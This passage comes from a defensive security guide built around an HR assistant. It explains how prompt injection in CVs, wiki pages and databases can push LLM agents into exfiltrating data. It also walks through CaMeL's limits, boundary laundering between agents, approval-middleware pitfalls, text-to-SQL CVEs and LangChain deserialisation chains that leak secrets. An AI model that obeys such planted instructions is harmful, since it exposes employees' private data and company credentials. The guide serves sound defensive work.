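Li and colleagues, who developed ToolFence, measured an overhead of 12.95× for CaMeL and 1.63× for ToolFence on the cases they timed. An independent comparison would be more convincing. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a drawback to CaMeL when they tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several cooperating agents. Adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was 13.4 points.

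One reason is that the planning model has to write code for data it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can read the leave database's reply and identify which number is the balance. CaMeL's planner needs the format in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output. A developer has to write this description only once per tool, and stronger models seem to handle the restriction better.

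Better models can't solve the problem if the next step appears only in a document. Ines might ask the assistant to follow the onboarding checklist for a new employee. An ordinary agent would read the checklist and carry out each item, but CaMeL's planner can't read it, so the plan can't include actions that appear only in the checklist. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that emails a code and tells the user to enter it on another page. The agent has to follow that outside instruction to log in.

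ToolFence is more flexible here because it keeps the ordinary agent loop and checks each proposed call. Before the agent reads any documents, a separate model turns the user's request into permissions that specify the tool, the sensitive arguments and the number of uses. For Ines's email, the permission might allow one message to the warehouse manager. Code then checks each call against these permissions. If they omit a legitimate step, another model can grant an additional permission. This allows the agent to finish tasks that would fail under a fixed plan, but the decision to grant the permission again depends on a model's judgment.

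CaMeL is also harder to add to an existing application. Its planner and interpreter replace the loop that LangChain's `create_agent` supplies, so a team would have to rebuild much of the agent and write policies for its tools. CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that checks the whole plan before it runs and returns any violation to the planner for correction. The extension can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before an action. However, it sometimes rejects a safe plan because it considers paths the program would never take.

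### What CaMeL does not prevent

CaMeL controls where data can go but doesn't check whether it is true. A hostile CV could make the second model output a false claim that the CV's author is the only applicant with a forklift licence. The program would store that claim in `names` and email it to the warehouse manager, as Ines asked. Debenedetti and colleagues described the same problem in 2024 with a hotel listing that makes an assistant recommend that hotel. Such an attack needs no extra tool call and sends nothing to the attacker. It has the same result as a false document in the knowledge base.

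Untrusted data can also affect which actions in the plan the program takes. Suppose Ines asks the assistant to invite applicants who meet the requirements and reject the others. The plan includes both emails, and the program picks which one to send based on the second model's assessment. An applicant who manipulates that assessment gets an invitation, even though the program follows its plan and the policy allows the call. A safer version would prepare the two lists and let Ines send the emails.

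The user's request is trusted input to the planner, so text that Ines pastes from an applicant's email may be treated as an instruction. Tallam and Miller also note that a summary can repeat a hostile instruction to a person, who may then follow it. For example, the assistant could tell Ines to send an applicant's documents to a certain address, and she might do it.

A program can reveal private data through the number or timing of its calls. If it contacts an outside service once for each of Piotr's sick days, the service can count the days even if no message mentions his health. Limiting or combining the calls would hide the number, but whoever writes the policy has to anticipate the leak.

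CaMeL is also vulnerable to hostile tool descriptions, because its planner has to know what the tools do and CaMeL treats their descriptions as trusted. In the test by Li and colleagues, attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 12.3% of the time against CaMeL, compared with 38.1% without a defence. The developer still needs to review descriptions from outside servers before the planner reads them.

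### Instructions that pass between agents

The HR assistant might be expanded into several agents, one that searches records, one that sends messages and one that coordinates the other two. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system.

They built such a system with GPT-5.2 and asked it to send a colleague a summary of the job applicants in a database. The database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The instruction didn't affect the database agent's plan or the coordinator's, because neither planner received the records. The coordinator's program then pasted the summary, which included the instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner processed the instruction and added a step to its plan to email the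 attacker.

Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the untrusted label disappeared when one agent's data became another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. In their version of AgentDojo, it accounted for every successful attack on agents individually protected by CaMeL. CaMeL had reduced the average attack success rate across the five models from 12.9% to 0.2%.

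The paper also proves that the problem is general, assuming that an agent can call any of its tools and use one tool's output in a call to another. If a system has at least two such agents, and one of their tools can return untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence another agent's plan.

The solution splits each message between agents into an instruction, which may contain only trusted text, and data from tools, which travels as variables that the next planner can't read. The interpreter enforces this separation and keeps the labels. This reduced attack success to 0.0% and lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

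Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their agents without data policies, so these results show only whether hostile text could change which tools ran. An attacker might still have changed the contents of a permitted message.

A LangGraph or LlamaIndex application with several agents has the same weakness if one agent's output becomes the next agent's request. The developer can reduce the risk without CaMeL by passing fixed fields between agents, such as an applicant's number and a message type, instead of free text.

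### Narrow tools and per-user credentials

Most developers will start with simpler controls that work within their existing framework. The principle is least privilege, which means giving each part of a program only the access it needs. The table applies several controls to the three effects:

| Control | Wrong tool | Wrong arguments | Data through a permitted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer only the tools a task needs | Stops it if the task doesn't need that tool | No effect | No effect |
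| Remove arguments that the model doesn't need | Limits the damage | Stops changes to those arguments | Helps if the tool can't carry free text |
| Use the current user's credentials | Limits the damage to that user's access | Stops access to other users' records | No effect on data the user may read |
| Ask a person to approve | Works if the person notices | Works if the request shows the arguments | Works only if the person reads the contents |
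| CaMeL with suitable policies | Stops tools outside the plan | Blocks untrusted values | Blocks readers without permission |

The first control resembles a defence in the original AgentDojo paper. The model had to choose its tools from the user's request before reading any untrusted data, which reduced attack success against GPT-4o to 7.5%. Many user tasks only required reading data, whereas the attacker's goal required sending or changing something. But in 17% of cases, the user's task already needed every tool the attacker wanted.

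Choosing the tools in advance is also difficult if the result of one step determines the next. In a long conversation, an injected instruction could remain in the history until the user asks for something that makes the tool it targets available. The HR assistant reloads old messages from its checkpoints, so the developer would have to remove text retrieved earlier as well as limit the tools for each question.

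The HR assistant's email tool is far too broad. Marta needs it only to get an answer confirmed in writing, so her version should have no recipient argument. Server code would take her address from the login session instead. An injected instruction could then make the assistant send Marta an unwanted email, but couldn't make it email her data to a stranger.

HR officers also write to applicants. Their tool could accept only an application number and one of a few message types, such as an invitation or a request for documents. The server would look up the address and fill in a standard text. This would prevent the model from adding staff salaries to an invitation, but Ines would have to write any unusual message herself. The next section describes what can go wrong in the opposite case, where a tool accepts a whole database query.

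Per-user credentials limit the damage if the model supplies a wrong argument. The model now writes the employee number for the leave-balance tool, and the server process holds a database password that gives access to every employee's record. An injected instruction in a wiki page might make the model replace Marta's number with Piotr's. As with the search filter, the server should take the number from her session. If the server also uses a database login that can read only her record, the database will refuse a request for Piotr's even if the tool's code contains a mistake.

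This helps less in Ines's case, because her credentials would have allowed the assistant to read Piotr's file in the opening example. For officers, the developer needs to restrict what the tools can send and where. Separate sessions would also help, because an assistant that reads CVs doesn't need access to personnel files in the same request.

### Approval before a tool runs

LangChain has middleware, code that runs around the agent's normal steps, that can pause a tool call until a person reviews it. In LangChain's *human in the loop*, as of November 2026, the developer lists the tools that need approval and the decisions allowed for each. The reviewer can approve the call, edit its arguments, reject it or respond in place of the tool. LangGraph saves the agent's state in a checkpoint while the agent waits.

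LlamaIndex's workflows offered a similar pause in 2025. A tool can emit an event asking for a person's input and wait for an event with the answer. The developer writes that check into each tool that needs it, whereas LangChain's middleware uses one list for the agent. In either framework, a new tool can run without approval if the developer forgets the check.

Several details of the LangChain middleware affect whether a rejection really stops an action:

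- "Respond" is for tools whose purpose is to ask the user something. The model receives the person's message as a successful tool result. A reviewer who types "do not send this" there, instead of choosing "reject", may leave the model believing that the email went out.
- From version 1.3.3, the developer can supply a condition that decides which calls need approval. LangChain evaluates it again when the agent resumes. If the result has changed so that approval is no longer necessary, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected it. For example, a developer might require approval only outside office hours. Ines rejects a suspicious evening email at nine the next morning, the condition no longer applies, and the assistant sends it.
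- From version 1.4.6, each call can have its own pause and decision. If a reviewer's program sends several answers together and one is invalid, some of the other tools may run while their requests still appear to be waiting. Answering those requests again would send the same emails twice.

A condition should therefore depend only on facts that don't change, such as the recipient's address, and the reviewer's program should check its answers before sending them.

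The reviewer also needs to see what the tool will do. An example in LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*, an undated reference page for the JavaScript library, builds an approval request for an email tool from the recipient and subject but leaves out the body. If an invitation to an applicant contained staff salaries, Ines would see a familiar address and an ordinary subject, and would have no reason to reject it. The HR assistant should show the complete message, any attachments, and whether the recipient came from her request, a company record or a CV.

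### Approval fatigue

People stop reading approval requests if nearly all are harmless. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, which weakens the protection. Suppose the HR assistant asks the officers to approve 150 emails a day, 250 days a year, and receives one hostile CV a year. The officers would approve about 37,500 ordinary emails for each one they needed to reject.

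Tallam and Miller recommend dividing actions by risk. Reading open information would need only a basic check of where the data came from. A change within the user's own environment would need confirmation if any argument came from an untrusted source. Sending email or money would keep the full policy checks and need approval from more than one person or through more than one method. They expect this to prompt users less often, but they didn't test it with users.

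Two approvals for every email would be too much for the HR assistant, but its developer could remove most of them by narrowing the tools first. With narrower tools, Marta's confirmations could go only to her own address and standard invitations would contain no text from the model, so neither would need approval. An officer would review all free-text messages, even those sent inside the company, because an email about Piotr's surgery could do harm if it went to his manager. The officer would also review anything addressed outside the company except standard invitations.

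When Marta approves tool calls, she can catch an email triggered by a wiki page, because she knows what she asked for. Her approval is no safeguard when she herself types a request for a colleague's data, so the server has to refuse access even if she approves.

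## Database queries written by the model: the LlamaIndex JSONalyze flaw

The HR assistant's leave-balance tool accepts an employee number and returns a balance. It can't count how many of Marta's leave days fell on a Friday, because nobody wrote a function for that. A developer can cover such questions with a text-to-SQL tool. The model turns the question into a database query, and the application runs whatever the model writes, even a query that deletes everybody's leave records.

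### Why query parameters can't help

Query parameters, which fixed some of the vector-store flaws, protect a statement that the developer has written:

`SELECT balance FROM leave WHERE employee = ?`

The application supplies the employee number in place of the question mark. For Marta's question about Fridays, the model writes the whole statement:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM leave_days WHERE employee = 2117 AND weekday = 'Friday'`

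The application could still pass 2117 and "Friday" as parameters, but the model has also chosen the operation, the table and the conditions. If the model left out the employee number, the query would still be valid SQL but would count every employee's Fridays.

LlamaIndex's release of 6 December 2024 contains a fix for each situation. According to LlamaIndex's *ChangeLog*, the search component DuckDBRetriever now uses a prepared statement, a form of parameterised query. JSONalyzeQueryEngine couldn't be fixed this way because a model writes its SQL, so LlamaIndex moved the engine to another package.

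Tools that have a model write Cypher, a query language for graph databases, have the same problem. So do tools that have it write Python to analyse a table. Python is the most dangerous of these because, without a sandbox, it can do anything the server process can, including read passwords and keys.

### How JSONalyze answers a question

LlamaIndex added JSONalyze in version 0.9.35, in January 2024, for analysing lists of records that another service returns in JSON. Suppose the payroll system returns this year's leave requests and Ines, the HR officer, asks for their average length. JSONalyze works as follows:

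1. It creates a temporary SQLite database in memory and loads the records into a table called `items`. SQLite is a small database that runs inside the application's own process.
2. The model receives Ines's question and the table's column names and types, but not the rows.
3. A parser extracts the SQL from the model's reply.
4. SQLite runs it.
5. A second model call receives the question, the SQL, the column names and the results, and writes the answer.

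LlamaIndex's *JSONalyze Query Engine* (June 2026 copy) uses data about 16 invented people. When asked for their average age, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote `SELECT AVG(age) FROM items`, which returned 29.375.

A comment on a leave request can't influence the SQL directly, because the first model call doesn't include the rows. It can reach the second call if the query returns it, and may then change the answer. Hostile text can influence the SQL through the question or through column names, if an outsider controls them. If an agent uses JSONalyze as a tool, the agent writes the question, possibly just after reading a hostile CV.

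The answers can also be wrong without an attacker. Asked for the most common major among 16 people who all had different majors, the model wrote a query that returned only the top row, and the answer was sociology. In LlamaIndex's notebook of the same name, which rebuilds the engine step by step, the model was asked how many people worked in science or engineering. The answer was zero, although the list includes a physicist, a chemist and a civil engineer. A support checker that compared these answers with the query results would probably approve them, because the mistakes are in the queries.

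### What an attacker could do

The flaw is CVE-2024-12911. NVD's *CVE-2024-12911 Detail* describes it as SQL injection through prompt injection, which an attacker can use to create arbitrary files and make the service unavailable. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1555* (2026) rates its severity 7.1 out of 10, with no impact on confidentiality, a low impact on integrity and a high impact on availability.

The damage is limited because the database is temporary. A statement that deletes `items` destroys only a copy that the application was about to discard. But SQLite can attach database files on disk and create them if they don't exist, which is probably how the attack creates files. Python's SQLite module runs one statement per call, and JSONalyze creates a new database for each question, so an attacker can't attach an existing file in one statement and read it in the next. This is inferred from the code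 and was not tested.

A slow query can make the whole HR assistant unavailable, because SQLite shares a process with it.

The confidentiality rating doesn't cover leaks caused by a developer loading too much data. If the list contains everyone's leave requests and Marta can use the tool, an ordinary query can return the reason for Piotr's absence. The server should remove other people's records before loading the list. JSONalyze also puts the SQL and column names in the response metadata, so an application that sends the whole response object to the browser reveals them.

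### Why the records list different fixed versions

NVD gives 0.5.1 as the fixed version, and OSV gives 0.12.3. The release history suggests that the two numbers belong to different packages:

| Package | Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `llama-index` | 0.9.35 | 22 January 2024 | Adds JSONalyze |
| `llama-index-core` | 0.12.3 | 6 December 2024 | Moves JSONalyze to the experimental package |
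| `llama-index-experimental` | 0.5.1 | By 17 December 2024 | Probably the first version to include JSONalyze |
| `llama-index-experimental` | 0.5.2 | 17 December 2024 | Fixes import errors in JSONalyze |

Version 0.5.1 can't refer to `llama-index`, which didn't contain JSONalyze until 0.9.35. The changelog doesn't list `llama-index-experimental` 0.5.1, but that number comes just before the release that fixed the imports.

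If this is right, version 0.12.3 removed the flaw from the main package and version 0.5.1 added it to the experimental one. LlamaIndex left a small class in the core package that raises an error when an application tries to create the engine. The error message in the September 2025 copy refers developers to the experimental package and includes a warning that the engine there still "allows for arbitrary file creation".

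A vulnerability scanner can give wrong results if it uses the wrong version number. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-12911* (2025) lists LlamaIndex versions before 0.5.1 as affected. A scanner that applied this range to `llama-index` would flag old releases without JSONalyze and miss every release that had it. A scanner that used OSV's range would flag the releases with JSONalyze, but would miss an application that had updated the main package and installed the experimental one.

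A scanner would also miss code that a developer copied from LlamaIndex's step-by-step notebook. The notebook, still online in June 2026, runs the model's SQL without a list of permitted operations or a time limit. Installing a different version of LlamaIndex does not change the copied code.

### When a slow query is enough

Vanna is an open-source text-to-SQL library, and VannaQueryEngine connects it to LlamaIndex. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-58339* (2026) reports that in LlamaIndex versions up to 0.12.2, this engine runs model-written SQL without execution limits. An attacker who can ask it questions can exhaust the database's processor or memory.

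Such a query doesn't have to change anything or read forbidden data. Suppose the leave database has 150,000 requests, 50 of them Marta's, and she asks which colleagues' holidays overlap with hers. Comparing her requests with all the others takes 7.5 million comparisons. If the model leaves out the condition limiting one side to Marta, the database has to make 150,000², or 22.5 billion. At ten million comparisons per second, the first query takes less than a second and the second takes about 37 minutes. An attacker would try to cause this deliberately, but a model can also write the slow query by mistake.

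OpenCVE's *LlamaIndex <= 0.12.2 VannaQueryEngine SQL Execution Allows Resource Exhaustion* (2026) rates the Vanna flaw 8.7 out of 10, with harm to availability only. The JSONalyze flaw can also create files but has a lower score. However, the two scores use different versions of the rating system. For the HR assistant, the Vanna flaw could do more damage if other programs, such as payroll, use the same database.

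Updating to 0.12.3 may not help. The changelog lists no change to the Vanna integration between 0.12.2 and 0.12.11, released on 15 January 2025, so 0.12.2 may simply have been the newest version when somebody reported the flaw.

### Earlier flaws in LangChain and LlamaIndex

LangChain had similar flaws in chains that ran model-written SQL, Cypher and Python:

| Identifier | Component and version | What the model wrote |
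|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-29374 | LLMMathChain, up to 0.0.131 | Python, to solve arithmetic problems |
| CVE-2023-36189 | SQLDatabaseChain, before 0.0.247 | SQL |
| CVE-2024-8309 | GraphCypherQAChain, 0.2.5 | Cypher |

The first let an attacker run code on the server, the second exposed data, and the third let an attacker read, change or delete data in the graph. LangChain changed LLMMathChain to use NumExpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions, instead of general Python. A narrower language is a sound idea, but NumExpr's evaluation function could also run arbitrary code at the time, and that flaw received its own identifier, CVE-2023-39631. For graph queries, LangChain added the setting `allow_dangerous_requests`. In version 0.3 of LangChain's community package, GraphCypherQAChain doesn't start unless the developer sets this to `True`, but the setting doesn't restrict the queries.

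LlamaIndex tried to check model-written Python before running it, but a 2024 report described a way around its `safe_eval` function that let an attacker run code on the server. huntr, a platform that pays researchers for reporting flaws, lists the report in *run-llama / llama_index*. The reporter received $1,500. Researchers were still reporting ways around these checks in December 2025, although huntr marked those reports as duplicates. LlamaIndex provides PandasQueryEngine, which uses model-written Python to analyse tables, through its experimental package.

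### Who is responsible for the defaults

LlamaIndex expects the developer to limit the damage. Its undated tutorial *SQL Auto Vector Query Engine* warns that running arbitrary SQL can be a security risk and recommends "restricted roles, read-only databases, sandboxing, etc." The error message in JSONalyze likewise tells developers to use that engine in a secure environment.

The treatment of individual reports has been less consistent. As of May 2026, huntr's list shows a $750 reward for the JSONalyze report, but it marks a report about denial of service through VannaQueryEngine as "informative", with no reward. Several reports from June 2025 have the same status, including one about a database tool that accepts a whole SQL query and one about Cypher injection through a Neo4j tool. The list gives no reasons for these decisions.

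In January 2026, the security company VulnCheck nevertheless issued CVE-2024-58339 for the Vanna flaw. MITRE's record with the same title cites a huntr report, probably the one on the list, for its technical description. So the same behaviour seems to count as a serious vulnerability in one place and as information for developers in another.

LlamaIndex's maintainers have a good argument when the developer supplies the database connection. A text-to-SQL tool is supposed to run SQL. The maintainers can't know that the leave table contains medical reasons or which employees may read it, and only the company can create a restricted account.

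However, a default applies to every application whose developer doesn't change it, and developers often start from tutorial code. They may not see a warning either, since LlamaIndex's JSONalyze notebook has none. A default time limit would have been a reasonable precaution in the Vanna integration, and developers with slow reports could have raised it.

JSONalyze is harder for the maintainers to defend because LlamaIndex's own code creates the database and the connection, and the developer has no account to restrict. SQLite lets the program that opens a connection register a function that approves or refuses each operation while SQLite prepares a statement. LlamaIndex could have used this to allow only reads from `items` and calls to a few harmless functions such as `AVG`. That would have blocked file creation without affecting any query in its examples. LlamaIndex could also have interrupted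 queries that ran too long. Moving the engine to an experimental package made the risk more visible but left these controls to the developer.

### Five defences for one query

Suppose the HR assistant lets the model write SQL for a PostgreSQL database, and Marta asks about her Fridays. Because of a mistake or an injected instruction, the model writes a harmful statement instead of the count. The table shows how five defences perform against four such statements:

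| Defence | Reads Piotr's absences | Deletes leave records | Runs for 37 minutes | Writes a file on the database server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | No effect | Stops it | No effect | Stops it if the account has no file privileges |
| Row-level security | Stops it | Protects other people's records | No reliable effect | No effect |
| Allowlist applied to the parsed query | Stops it only if it also checks the employee number | Stops it | Stops some slow queries | Stops it |
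| Time limit | No effect | No effect on a fast deletion | Stops it | No effect on a fast write |
| Sandbox around the application | No effect | No effect | No effect on the database | No effect on the database server |

Using a read-only database account is the defence that takes the least effort, and a text-to-SQL tool for answering questions never needs write access. The account should have access only to the tables the tool needs, since read-only access to the whole database would still expose data such as salaries.

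**Row-level security.** The database adds a condition to every query on a table, whatever the query itself contains. If *T* is the leave table and *u* is the logged-in employee, a query that asks for *T* receives only:

*T*ᵤ = {*r* ∈ *T* : employee(*r*) = *u*}

Even if the model leaves out the employee number, its query would then count only Marta's Fridays. But the database has to identify who is asking. Many applications use one shared account and store the employee's number in a session variable. If the model's SQL can change that variable, it can read other employees' rows. Giving each employee a separate database account avoids this problem. PostgreSQL exempts a table's owner from these rules by default, so the application must not connect as the owner.

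Some questions can only be answered using other people's rows. If Marta may ask for her team's average sick leave, the developer could provide a separate table of averages. The table should leave out groups below a minimum size, because a small group's average can reveal one person's leave. If Marta and Piotr are the only two planners, the average is nine days and she took three, she can work out that Piotr took 2 × 9 − 3 = 15.

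An allowlist check parses the query and confirms that it is a single `SELECT` using only approved tables, columns and functions. This is safer than searching the text for words such as "delete", which may appear in an employee's comment and can be absent from a harmful query. The check has to cover functions because a `SELECT` can call one that writes data or changes a session variable. The parser also has to interpret SQL the same way the database does, or the check may approve a query that the database runs differently.

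Requiring a `LIMIT` keeps results short but doesn't cap the work the database does. LlamaIndex's query for the most common major ends in `LIMIT 1`, yet the database must still group and count every row before returning a result.

The database has to enforce the time limit itself, because a query may keep running after the application stops waiting for it. PostgreSQL has a setting for this, but a session can change it, so the allowlist must block that too. Even with a five-second limit, somebody could occupy the database by sending many queries at once, so the developer should also limit how many each employee can run at the same time.

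A **sandbox** limits a program's access to files, network, memory and secrets. It has little effect in the cases in the table because PostgreSQL runs outside the application. With JSONalyze, the database runs inside the application's process, so a sandbox can confine the files it creates and keep a runaway query from using all the server's resources. For model-written Python, the sandbox is the main defence. That sandbox shouldn't contain the mail password or the keys for the model provider, and it should receive only the records needed to answer the question.

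None of these defences catches a harmless query that answers the wrong question. Asking HR officers to approve each query wouldn't help much either, since most can't judge a page of SQL. The application could show a plain description of the filters it used, such as "approved leave, warehouse staff, 2026", but ordinary code should produce that description from the parsed query.

For employees like Marta, the safest design is to have developers write the queries. They could provide 20 or 30 for common questions, such as leave by weekday or by year. The model would choose one and supply values such as the year, while the server would take the employee number from the login session. Query parameters would then work again. Marta could no longer ask the model unusual questions, but she could send those to HR.

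The twelve HR officers have more use for free-form queries, and row-level security can't narrow their access because they are allowed to read every record. Their tool could use a read-only account on a separate copy of the leave database, with an allowlist and a time limit. A slow query then wouldn't affect the payroll system's database, and the copy could omit columns that reports don't need, such as the medical reasons for absences.

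## Model output reloaded as program objects: LangGrinch and the LangGraph checkpoint flaws

Model output can do harm immediately, as when a text-to-SQL tool runs it, or later, when the application saves and reloads it. LangGrinch, a flaw that LangChain fixed in December 2025, could turn part of a model's reply into a program object that read passwords from the server. LangGraph's checkpoint loader had a more dangerous flaw that let stored data specify code to run.

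### Why a reserved marker is dangerous

While the HR assistant is running, each message is an object in the server's memory. To store the message or send it elsewhere, the program has to serialise it, which means writing it out as text or bytes. Deserialisation turns that text or those bytes back into an object.

JSON, a common text format for storing data, can represent numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries (sets of named values), but has no notation for LangChain objects such as messages. LangChain therefore writes its objects as dictionaries with a reserved key, `lc`. When the loader finds that key, it builds a LangChain object instead of returning plain data.

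The trouble is that plain data can contain dictionaries too. Let *S*(*x*) be the saved form of a value *x*. The loader can restore every value correctly only if no two values have the same saved form:

*x* ≠ *y* ⇒ *S*(*x*) ≠ *S*(*y*)

LangChain's `dumps` and `dumpd` functions did not escape plain dictionaries that contained an `lc` key. If such a dictionary also had the right structure, its saved form was identical to that of a real object, and no loader could distinguish the two. The repaired functions escape any plain dictionary that has an `lc` key by wrapping it, so the loader returns it as data.

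### From a CV to the server's passwords

Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher reported LangGrinch (CVE-2025-68664), searched the loading code for a long time before finding the flaw, a missing escape in the saving code. The mistake had been there for two and a half years.

Suppose the HR assistant streams its replies through an older LangChain interface, and an applicant has hidden instructions in a CV. An attack would go as follows:

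1. Ines asks about forklift licences, and the search returns the CV. The model follows the hidden instructions and includes a dictionary with the `lc` key in its reply.
2. The dictionary ends up in the message metadata, in `additional_kwargs` or `response_metadata`.
3. The streaming code serialises the message without escaping the dictionary.
4. LangChain later loads the saved data and treats the dictionary as one of its own objects.

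ChatOllama also stores reasoning text in `additional_kwargs`, a field that developers may think of as a place for notes but that can carry an attack. The danger comes from dictionaries nested in that field. The reasoning text itself is a string, and it remains a string after loading even if it contains an imitation of the marker. This follows from the format and was not tested.

One type of object the loader recognises is a secret, which contains the name of an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to a program). The loader replaces the secret with the variable's value. Developers often keep passwords and keys in these variables. If the HR assistant's developers keep the mail password in one, an attacker who knows or guesses the variable's name could make the loader put the password into the message.

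The applicant can't see Ines's screen, so they still need a way to get the password out. Cyata found one using a connector in LangChain's Amazon package that sends a web request as soon as a program creates it. The attacker can choose the address and have the loader put a secret in the request. According to Cyata, the loader accepted this connector by default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) gives a shorter list of trusted packages that doesn't include Amazon's, so the two accounts differ on how many applications this route would work in.

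Accounts also differ on whether an attacker could run code. The loader could build prompt templates in Jinja2, a template language that can execute Python when a program fills in the template. Loading alone doesn't fill it in, and Cyata suspected that loading could lead directly to code execution but had not confirmed it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* states that attackers can execute arbitrary code, without mentioning that the template must be filled in. Cyata's narrower claim is better supported because it explains what must happen after loading for the code to run.

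The advisory calls model response fields the most common attack route, but its sample code starts with the marked dictionary already in the data. Cyata withheld its exploit. The published evidence is therefore strong for steps 3 and 4, but neither source reports how often an attacker can make a model and its connector complete steps 1 and 2.

### Which applications were exposed

An application needed an unpatched version of `langchain-core` and at least one of twelve features that save or load objects:

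| What the feature handles | Features |
|---|---|
| Streamed replies | `astream_events` version 1; `astream_log` |
| Chat history | `RunnableWithMessageHistory` |
| Stored documents | `InMemoryVectorStore.load`; `create_lc_store` or `create_kv_docstore`; `MultiVectorRetriever` with a byte store |
| Saved model outputs | Caches from `langchain-community` |
| Execution logs | `StringRunEvaluatorChain`; `LangSmithRunChatLoader` |
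| Prompts and other objects shared online | `hub.pull` |
| Anything the developer passes in | `dumps` or `dumpd` followed by `load` or `loads`; `load` or `loads` on untrusted data |

Version 2 of `astream_events` was not vulnerable. An HR assistant that used it could still have been exposed through another row of the table, for example if a developer loaded old conversations from the execution log to test a new model. The test might run months after the applicant sent the CV, on the developer's computer, which has different passwords.

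The loader also needed permission to read environment variables before it could reveal a secret, and it had that permission by default. If the permission was turned off, an attacker could still make the loader build objects from the approved packages.

OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) records GitHub's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. NVD rated the flaw differently in January 2026, and its rating works out at 8.2. The only disagreement is about scope, which means whether the damage extends beyond the part of the system that the vulnerable program controls. The scoring formula adds a value for ease of attack, 3.89 in both ratings, to a value for impact and rounds up:

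- Scope unchanged: 4.22 + 3.89 = 8.11, which becomes 8.2
- Scope changed: 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) ≈ 9.3

The environment variables belong to the same process as LangChain, which is a reason to leave the scope unchanged. But a stolen key gives access to the model provider or the mail system, where most of the damage to the company would occur.

### The December fix

LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of `langchain-core`. Besides adding the missing escape, it changed three defaults of the loading functions:

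| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `secrets_from_env` | The loader may read environment variables | It may not |
| `allowed_objects` | Classes from several LangChain packages | `"core"`, which means classes from `langchain-core` |
| `init_validator` | No check on Jinja2 templates | Rejects them |

The new defaults matter because escaping happens only when the application saves data. A conversation that the HR assistant saved before the update may contain an unescaped marker, which the updated loader would presumably still treat as an object. The loader would not look up a secret, however, unless the developer had turned that permission back on.

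The advisory is unclear about what `"core"` allows. According to the advisory, this setting is limited to `langchain-core`, but connectors for OpenAI and Anthropic will also load without changes. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by listing the permitted classes, as LangChain recommends.

Public records again differ on which versions are affected. *PYSEC-2026-373* lists only releases before 0.3.81, while NVD and OSV's 2025 record also include 1.0.0 to 1.2.4. Developers also have to check which version of `langchain-core` is installed, since other LangChain packages install it automatically.

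LangChain's JavaScript library had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-68665. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025), it has a severity score of 8.6, and versions 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 of `@langchain/core` fix it. An attacker could extract secrets only if the application had turned on `secretsFromEnv`.

### An allowlist that was still too broad

In May 2026, LangChain published a second flaw in the same mechanism, CVE-2026-44843. Three of the twelve features (the two older streaming interfaces and `RunnableWithMessageHistory`) still loaded data with a very broad list of permitted classes. The December fix had narrowed the default, but LangChain's older code could override it by passing `"all"`.

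An attacker could not use this to load arbitrary Python objects, only those on LangChain's full list. The advisory, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026), gives four conditions that an application must meet to be exposed:

1. It accepts structured input, such as JSON, from an untrusted user or a network request.
2. It doesn't reduce this input to a fixed, harmless form before passing it to LangChain.
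3. LangChain's record of the run keeps the nested dictionaries or lists.
4. The application uses a feature that later loads this record.

Here the attacker sends the dictionary directly instead of getting a model to write it. Suppose Marta's browser sends her question as JSON and the server passes the whole structure to LangChain. If an employee altered the request, LangChain could turn part of it into a system message and save it in the chat history. On later turns, the model would receive the forged message in the same role as the company's instructions.

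Turning off `secrets_from_env` did not remove every risk to credentials either, because some classes read keys from the environment on their own when instantiated, or contact an address that the attacker supplies.

The May release also fixed a flaw in the escaping. LangChain has to leave its own placeholders for secrets unescaped, and the advisory describes a bypass in the function that checks for them. Attackers could use this bypass to get a dictionary for some other object past the escape. The first fix had closed the route that Cyata described, but both of its layers were incomplete because the escape exempted too much and some callers ignored the stricter allowlist.

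Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fix both problems. LangChain also decided to deprecate the three older features, warning developers to stop using them before it removes them. That is better than a third repair, though applications written two or three years ago are the most likely to depend on them.

The HR assistant needs only a string from Marta's browser, so a simple server check that rejects anything else would have prevented the direct attack, whatever the version. A marker typed into the question would then have remained text.

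### A false checkpoint in the search results

LangGraph's checkpoints were vulnerable in a different way. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes three flaws that Check Point reported to LangChain in November 2025. Yarden Porat had also reported LangGrinch.

The function `get_state_history()` returns earlier checkpoints. The HR assistant might use it to show Marta her past conversations. The function accepts a filter on the checkpoints' metadata, which consists of key-value pairs such as `step: 1`. Developers can use a LangGraph component called a checkpointer to store checkpoints in SQLite, the small database that JSONalyze also uses.

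That component passed the filter's values to SQLite as parameters but pasted the keys into the query as text, so a developer who tested only hostile values would have missed the flaw (CVE-2025-67644). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025) rates it 7.3 and states that applications were at risk if they accepted filter keys from untrusted sources.

Porat combined this flaw with CVE-2026-28277, in the code that loads checkpoints:

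1. The attacker sends a filter with SQL in one of its keys.
2. The altered query returns an extra row that looks like a checkpoint. Its contents come from the attacker's request, and the database never stores them.
3. LangGraph deserialises the checkpoint in each row, including the false one.
4. The loader reads from the data which Python function to call and what argument to give it, and calls that function on the server.

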